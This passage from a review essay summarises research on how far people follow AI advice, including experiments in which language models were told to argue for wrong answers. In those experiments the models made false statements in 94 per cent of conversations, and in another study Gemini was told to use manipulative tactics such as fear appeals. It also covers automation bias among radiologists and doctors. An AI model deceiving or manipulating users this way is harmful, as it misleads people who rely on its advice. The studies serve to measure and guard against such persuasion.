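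Part of the reason is that 83 per cent leaves little room to rise. In Experiment 3, where people were sure of their answers and harder to persuade, feedback about a good record increased the adviser's success from 38 to 67 per cent, so trust can evidently grow. The starting figure in Experiment 4 was also too high for a fair comparison, because the adviser was arguing for the truth, which is easier to defend, on about 80 per cent of the first questions it was based on but only about half of the fifth questions. A comparison that avoided most of this imbalance showed a rise from 74 to 90 per cent (*p* = .04), although another way of adjusting for it gave a weaker result (*p* = .10). The evidence that trust starts high is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does not grow.

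People may have started out trusting the AI because the chatbots they had used before were usually right. In Experiment 4, 94 per cent of those who talked to the AI recognised that it was one, although the researchers had called it only "an advisor".

The AI's arguments also mattered more than the fact that the advice came from an AI. In Experiment 3, participants who had no conversation saw a single message in which "the LLM Assistant" named an answer without giving reasons. These messages persuaded 17 per cent of people, while conversations persuaded 42 per cent. If people simply deferred to AI, the messages should have worked almost as well as the conversations.

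Experiment 4 also included human advisers, which Shaw and Nave's experiments did not. Other participants played the adviser and were likewise told to argue for a set answer. They persuaded 50 per cent of people on the first question, and a good record hardly helped them. On the fifth question they persuaded 51 per cent if they had always been right and 45 per cent if they had been right half the time. Their explanations may have offset the benefit of having been right, because even when arguing for the truth they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for the AI. One wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI's advantage over people could therefore come from better arguments, a greater readiness to trust AI, or both.

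### Rating an adviser as unreliable and still following it

At the end of Experiment 1, people whose adviser had been wrong four times rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. Their average rating was 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent of them had accepted its answer to the fifth question. Jones and colleagues see this as an example of the difference between trust and reliance.

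The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The fifth question in Experiment 1 was one that participants had felt unsure about, with an average confidence of 21 out of 100. Someone with no confidence at all in a two-option answer would switch half the time by chance, and someone completely sure would never switch. The researchers therefore estimated the chance of switching as half of the missing confidence:

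(1 − 0.21) ÷ 2 = 0.395, or about 40 per cent

By this estimate, the always-wrong adviser's persuasion rate was about 21 percentage points above chance. Participants also rated the adviser after learning the answer to the fifth question, so for those it had just misled, the low rating may reflect an error they did not know about when they followed its advice.

Still, 61 per cent is high. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because its answer shows which option to reject. People who had fully learned the pattern would almost never have followed the adviser.

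A similar gap appeared without feedback in Experiment 2. The always-wrong adviser was as persuasive as the always-right one, but people thought it had been wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They seem to have formed a vague impression of its quality without acting on it. The ratings might also follow from their behaviour, since people who had rejected some of the adviser's claims would remember it as less accurate.

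Even with feedback, people could not tell why the adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser was always wrong rated two explanations about equally likely: that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). People who mistake deliberate falsehoods for accidental errors might keep trusting the system on subjects where it has not yet failed.

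### Need for cognition, expertise and confidence

Participants in the first three experiments filled in a 30-item questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Its ten subscales cover traits such as self-control, willingness to gamble and need for cognition. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were about 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt its answer.

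Need for cognition was the only subscale with a statistically significant result after correction for testing ten subscales. That result was for how far people's confidence moved towards the adviser's answer (3.6 points, corrected *p* = .009). The result for whether they adopted the answer fell just short of the usual significance threshold (corrected *p* = .054).

The subscale has only three items, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", and a measure this short tends to understate a trait's effect. If its reliability were 0.60, the true difference would be about 5 percentage points per standard deviation. Participants also completed the subscale after the conversations, and the conversations could have affected how they saw themselves.

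Feedback had a much larger effect than need for cognition. In Experiment 3, it reduced the always-wrong adviser's success by 27 percentage points. The adviser's success would differ by only about 8 points between people one standard deviation above and below the average in need for cognition. This comparison is rough, because the figure for need for cognition is an average over many questions and conditions, while the figure for feedback comes from a single question.

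The result for need for cognition also doesn't show that people high in the trait had better judgement. Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the adviser was arguing for the truth, but did not test whether the trait reduced acceptance of false answers more than acceptance of true ones. People high in need for cognition may have been harder to persuade of anything. Participants did not take the CRT, so the results provide no direct evidence about cognitive reflection.

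People who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were slightly more accurate and more confident on questions in those subjects, but the adviser persuaded them about as often as it persuaded others. In probability, if anything, it persuaded them more often (*p* = .04). Few participants had advanced training, so these results may not apply to real experts. Jones and colleagues suggest that expertise may be less useful than a willingness to think carefully about an argument, but need for cognition had only a small effect in their data, which is a reason for caution about this suggestion.

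Confidence in a particular answer mattered more, mainly for people who were right. The next table shows the AI's estimated success, based on an analysis of 677 disagreements across the four experiments.

| Person's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

Greater confidence lowered the AI's success by 22 percentage points among people who were right and by 6 among those who were wrong. Confidence seems to have helped people tell good arguments from bad ones when it was based on real knowledge. People who are sure and right often know why, which can help them find the flaw in an argument. Those who are sure but wrong lack that knowledge, and the adviser's argument may be sound.

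Some false positions were also hard for the AI to defend. In the sourdough puzzle, the starter fills its jar on day 10, so the jar must have been half full on day 9. When a model had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54 per cent of conversations, compared with 8 per cent for all false positions. As with the bat and the ball, anyone can check the answer with a little arithmetic, and once a participant has done so, the model has few arguments left.

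In these experiments, however, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that tend to mislead people, so the figure would be lower for most everyday questions. Even when people were sure and right, the AI talked an estimated 60 per cent of them out of their answer.

### When the AI argues for the truth

The traits that make people resist a misleading AI could also make them resist a truthful one. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, examined conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed the theory with the AI and then rated their belief again. In the second of two new experiments, belief fell by 14.6 points after these conversations and by 1.4 points after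 conversations on unrelated subjects, such as cats and dogs.

The group with unrelated conversations shows how much people with a given trait would have changed their rating anyway, which makes it possible to test for moderation. In the table of main results, a positive figure means that the AI reduced false beliefs more among people who scored higher on the trait.

| Trait | Change in the AI's effect | 95% interval |
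|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI, per point on a seven-point scale | 2.1 points | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Actively open-minded thinking, per standard deviation | 3.7 points | 0.5 to 7.0 |
| Earlier exposure to counterarguments, per standard deviation | −0.7 points | −3.5 to 2.1 |
| Education, per standard deviation | −2.6 points | −5.3 to 0.1 |

The result for trust is the best supported, because it pools 2,594 people from three experiments, two of them from 2024, and participants reported their trust before the conversation. More trusting people moved further towards the truth, just as they moved further towards falsehood in the puzzle and headline experiments. But the AI reduced belief by 10.7 points even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

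Actively open-minded thinking is the closest of these traits to cognitive reflection. The result comes from 623 participants in one of the 2024 experiments, who filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after talking to the AI. Those who had discussed their conspiracy theory scored about the same as those who had discussed something else, which makes it less likely that people described themselves as more open-minded because they had changed their minds. The statistical evidence is mixed, since the conventional test was significant (*p* = .009) but the Bayes factor was 1.09, meaning that a model with the interaction fitted the data hardly better than one without it.

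Neither of the two measures related to knowledge made a clear difference to how much people changed their minds. People who had already heard many arguments against their theory were about as likely to change their minds as those who had not. More educated people may have changed their minds slightly less, but the estimate is compatible with no difference. Both measures of knowledge are indirect, because a person can have a degree or have heard many arguments without knowing the facts that the AI presents.

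Costello and colleagues found that most of the persuasive effect came from factual argument. In their first experiment, an AI that could use evidence reduced belief by 10.9 points, while one told to persuade without facts or reasoning reduced it by 3.8. This helps to explain why open-minded people might respond more, since they are readier to change their minds when they see evidence. It also suggests that an AI could mislead open-minded people with false statements, which they may treat as evidence if they can't check them. When Jones and colleagues had models argue for wrong answers, the models made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations.

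### Differences between people and differences between situations

Research on tailored messages gives indirect evidence of how much people differ in what persuades them. If people with different traits needed very different arguments, an AI with information about those traits should be much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites conflicting results on this. It reports that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found only small effects from tailoring, and that packing messages with facts mattered more. In another experiment it cites, messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive. It suggests that the studies may disagree because they defined and carried out tailoring differently.

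Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policies, investments or food supplements, and was sometimes instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side. The model was much more persuasive than the cards on investments and somewhat more persuasive on policies. It did least well on supplements, where in one comparison it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

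The researchers asked participants about their trust in AI and their understanding of it, but their main comparisons are across subjects and countries. Participants in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. These measured how often people changed their minds or acted on their views, not how much the AI added to the effect of the cards, so they do not show that people in one country are more susceptible to AI than people in another.

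### Whether resisting persuasion is the right goal

Suppose that need for cognition makes people 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt an AI's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Its value then depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree, which was 71 per cent of the time for Küper and colleagues' dermatologists. At that rate, each additional standard deviation of the trait would change a person's accuracy in such disagreements by

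3.9 × (0.29 − 0.71) = −1.6 percentage points

If the AI were the one that was wrong 71 per cent of the time, the same resistance would raise accuracy by 1.6 points. A trait that reduces all persuasion equally therefore works like general distrust.

A reflective person who judges arguments well should be less persuadable than others when the AI is wrong and more persuadable when it is right. The results for open-minded thinking in *Just the Facts* fit the second prediction. But that AI always argued for the truth, so people who give way to any well-supported argument would have produced the same result. Researchers need to test the same people with both true and false arguments to distinguish good judgement from a general readiness to be persuaded.

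In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a ten-question quiz and paid them for right answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Participants working alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. Those who chatted with Claude got 82.4 per cent right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent right when it argued for the wrong one.

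Claude therefore raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15.1 points when it was wrong. At those rates, people would do better with Claude than alone if it were right more than about 55 per cent of the time.

The participants' resistance also became more selective during the quiz. Their agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their agreement with its right answers fell by only about 0.5 points, which was not a significant decline. A rough calculation suggests that chance is unlikely to explain this difference. Unlike the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, these participants earned money for accuracy. They could also answer more of the questions without help than the students could, which would have made errors easier to catch.

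Catching an error seems to have made people more wary of Claude's later advice. Liu and colleagues identified participants who had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Agreement with Claude on later questions was 60.5 per cent after such an experience and 72.6 per cent otherwise. Among people who chatted with a human persuader, the corresponding figures were nearly equal, at 59.1 and 60.0 per cent. The difference with Claude is therefore probably not explained entirely by people who catch errors being more knowledgeable or more sceptical to begin with.

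Giving participants the CRT and a questionnaire on open-minded thinking before such a quiz would show whether reflective people become selective sooner.

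## Automation bias among professionals: experience, training and personal differences

Most participants in the experiments on puzzles, headlines and quizzes were students or online volunteers with little at stake. Professionals such as pilots and radiologists know their subject and have to answer for the outcome, so one might expect them to catch more of an AI's errors. Researchers asked this question long before chatbots existed, because automation bias, the habit of letting an automated cue replace one's own checking, was already a concern in aviation.

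*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises early flight simulator experiments that tested several safeguards against automation bias. People who were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less of this bias, but crews were as prone to it as individuals. In experiments on industrial process control, people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards.

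*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives a more pessimistic account, reporting that training, exposure to failures and prompts to verify have had little success. The two accounts may be compatible, because people can rely less on a system without getting better at spotting its errors. Some participants in this research followed the automation even after opening the information that showed it was wrong.

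Clinicians make similar errors. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews that found more automation bias under time pressure, including among experienced practitioners.

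### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) produced the clearest early estimate of how much experience protects against automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to be from an AI system. According to a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

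| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drops in accuracy are measured against readings with correct suggestions, so they include any help those suggestions gave and overstate the harm compared with having no AI. The experienced radiologists may also have done better because they were more skilled at reading mammograms, rather than because they examined the suggestions more critically.

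The AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez therefore treats the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible, but does not use its figures as estimates for routine screening.

An AI can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them.

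Two smaller experiments found that experience gave stronger protection against automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI tool and once without. In half of the scans, the tool wrongly marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these places in 63 per cent of readings without the tool, but in only 23 per cent with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 per cent both with and without the tool.

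The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the tool. They found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Over the whole set, they made about 11 more detections with the tool, but also 12 more recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan because of false alarms. Aneurysms are much rarer in ordinary practice than in this set, so there would be more false alarms for each extra detection. With only three readers at each level of experience, one unusual reader could have changed the pattern.

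In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. About half of the estimates were wrong. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step in 77 per cent of cases when the estimate was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 91 and 89 per cent.

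The advanced residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the experiment can't separate the effects of this training from those of their additional years of practice. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, and the cases described the findings in words. A resident who knew the rules could compare the estimate with the description without interpreting an image.

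### Doctors trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that examined whether doctors trained in AI could still be misled by a language model. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

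Doctors with access to error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those with access to flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 per cent with flawed ones.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the flawed cases account for the whole difference, doctors scored about 28 points lower on each. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

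Part of that loss may have occurred because the doctors lacked good advice, since the comparison group received sound recommendations. Another trial suggests that this part is small. Sánchez reports that the 50 doctors in that trial scored 76 per cent on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so these doctors made little use of advice that was usually better than their own judgement.

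The 20-hour course in the Pakistani trial did not make doctors immune to automation bias. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. With 22 doctors in each group, it was also too small to show whether years of practice made a difference.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different safeguard in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light rating derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9).

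The rating tells doctors which answers to doubt, so it works more like a second opinion than training. The rating would fail if the other models made the same mistake. Veeva's listing of the trial includes a plan to test whether the effect depends on a doctor's experience. But the width of the interval suggests that the trial could reliably detect a difference between more and less experienced doctors only if it were at least about 18 points, more than twice the overall effect.

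Medical knowledge gave doctors little protection against misleading AI advice when the disease was unfamiliar. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups.

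In the first experiment, 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, but they rated it 67.6 and 47.2. Lay volunteers had made the same mistakes in an earlier study.

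The doctors' trust in the labels also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recovered without the drug. They could still have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often in both groups. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels may have been sensible at first, since doctors normally work with classifications that others have tested.

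### Security and hiring

Military personnel can make mistakes by relying on automated systems too little as well as too much. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined how knowledge of AI relates to automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to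 the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. If the pattern is causal, a short introduction to AI could make people more prone to automation bias. But it may not be causal, because the study compared people who had chosen how much to learn about AI.

Kahn and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias. Their military training, their courses on AI or the kind of person who applies to West Point could explain this. Chatbots had also become much more familiar by the time the cadets took part in May 2025, at least two years after the public sample. Cadets are future officers, so the result does not show how years of service affect automation bias.

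Kupfer and colleagues tested warnings in a hiring task, although 90 per cent of their 93 participants were full-time students. Participants chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that overrated two applicants and underrated one. Some read that such systems make errors and were told to check all the relevant information. Others read that European law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it.

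The warning about errors led people to check more. In the first task, they opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. They did not choose significantly better applicants, but they rated their own decisions more highly (4.3 against 3.7 out of 5). The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking or choices. Every group already chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement.

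This conflicts with the flight simulator results on responsibility. Kupfer and colleagues point to earlier findings that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible only for the result. Participants in experiments may also expect to be evaluated regardless of the instructions.

### Why experience helps in some studies and not in others

Experience protected radiologists from automation bias to varying degrees, gave doctors no visible advantage in a study involving a fictitious drug, and may have made dermatologists somewhat less accurate. In the study by Küper and colleagues, more experienced dermatologists relied less on an AI that was usually right. The estimated effect through lower trust was small, about 0.1 percentage points per year of experience.

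| Study | Wrong advice | What professionals could check it against | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of suggestions | Mammogram | Smaller loss, but still large |
| Kim, Schramm and colleagues | False alarm in half of scans | Brain scan | No clear loss among the very experienced |
| Atman and colleagues | About half of estimates | Written findings | Almost no loss among advanced residents |
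| Küper and colleagues | 21% of suggestions | Photograph of the skin | Slightly less reliance |
| Vinas and colleagues | All labels uninformative | Patients' recoveries | Doctors misled much as lay people had been |

Task difficulty explains some of the differences. The very experienced readers of brain scans found 94 per cent of the aneurysms without AI, so they rarely needed the tool. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study in which an AI assistant improved pathologists' work overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. But difficulty does not explain the results of Vinas and colleagues, whose task involved one drug and two labels.

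Experience may also appear to help in one experiment and harm in another because the systems err at different rates. If experienced professionals follow less advice of every kind, they will look well protected when much of it is wrong, but not when most of it is right, as it was in the dermatology study. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study did as well as the less experienced ones when the suggestion was right.

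Automation bias may also depend on how reliable the system is. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more of it with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Experiments in which the system is often wrong may therefore overestimate how often professionals meet wrong advice in practice, but underestimate how likely they are to follow it.

The results are most consistent with a difference in how well professionals could check the advice independently. The advanced residents had written findings to compare with the AI's estimate. The doctors assessing the fictitious drug had no relevant knowledge and had to judge it from a sequence of recoveries. Mammograms fall in between, because the evidence is in the image but even specialists can find it ambiguous. Knowing that a system makes errors is of limited use to professionals who can't tell which answers are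 wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways, and none varied how easily the same professionals could check the same advice. Checking an AI's suggestion about an image also takes much the same skill as making the diagnosis, so the difficulty of the diagnosis is hard to separate from the ease of checking the advice.

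### Reflection and trust among professionals

None of these experiments with professionals reports CRT scores. The closest measure is need for cognition, which made no clear difference among the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study. It is therefore unknown whether a reflective doctor resists wrong advice better than an equally skilled but less reflective colleague. Most of the studies were also too small to detect such a difference, since the experiments with radiologists had only 9 to 27 participants.

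The evidence on trust is mixed. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on how far they followed its labels. But in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) found that psychology students who classified images of tissue with an AI's help copied more of its errors if they had more trust in AI in healthcare (a correlation of .47).

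Both studies measured trust only after the task, so the students' trust may partly reflect errors they had failed to notice. The doctors worked with a single set of labels and no other information about the patients, so even those who doubted the AI had little else to base a judgment on.

Atman and colleagues instead asked residents how confident they were in each of the AI's estimates. Advanced residents gave correct estimates a median rating of 5 out of 5 and wrong ones 1, while early-stage residents gave them 4 and 3. The advanced residents' trust closely matched the quality of each estimate. They rated each estimate after reading the case and making their own decision, so the ratings probably reflect their knowledge of breast imaging more than their general attitude to AI.

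In the hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, participants with more negative views of the group the algorithm disadvantaged were more likely to miss its bias. Someone who usually checks carefully may still overlook an error that fits a prejudice.

Professionals may also follow advice they do not believe. Two of the nine radiologists in the brain-scan study said they would feel obliged to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm.
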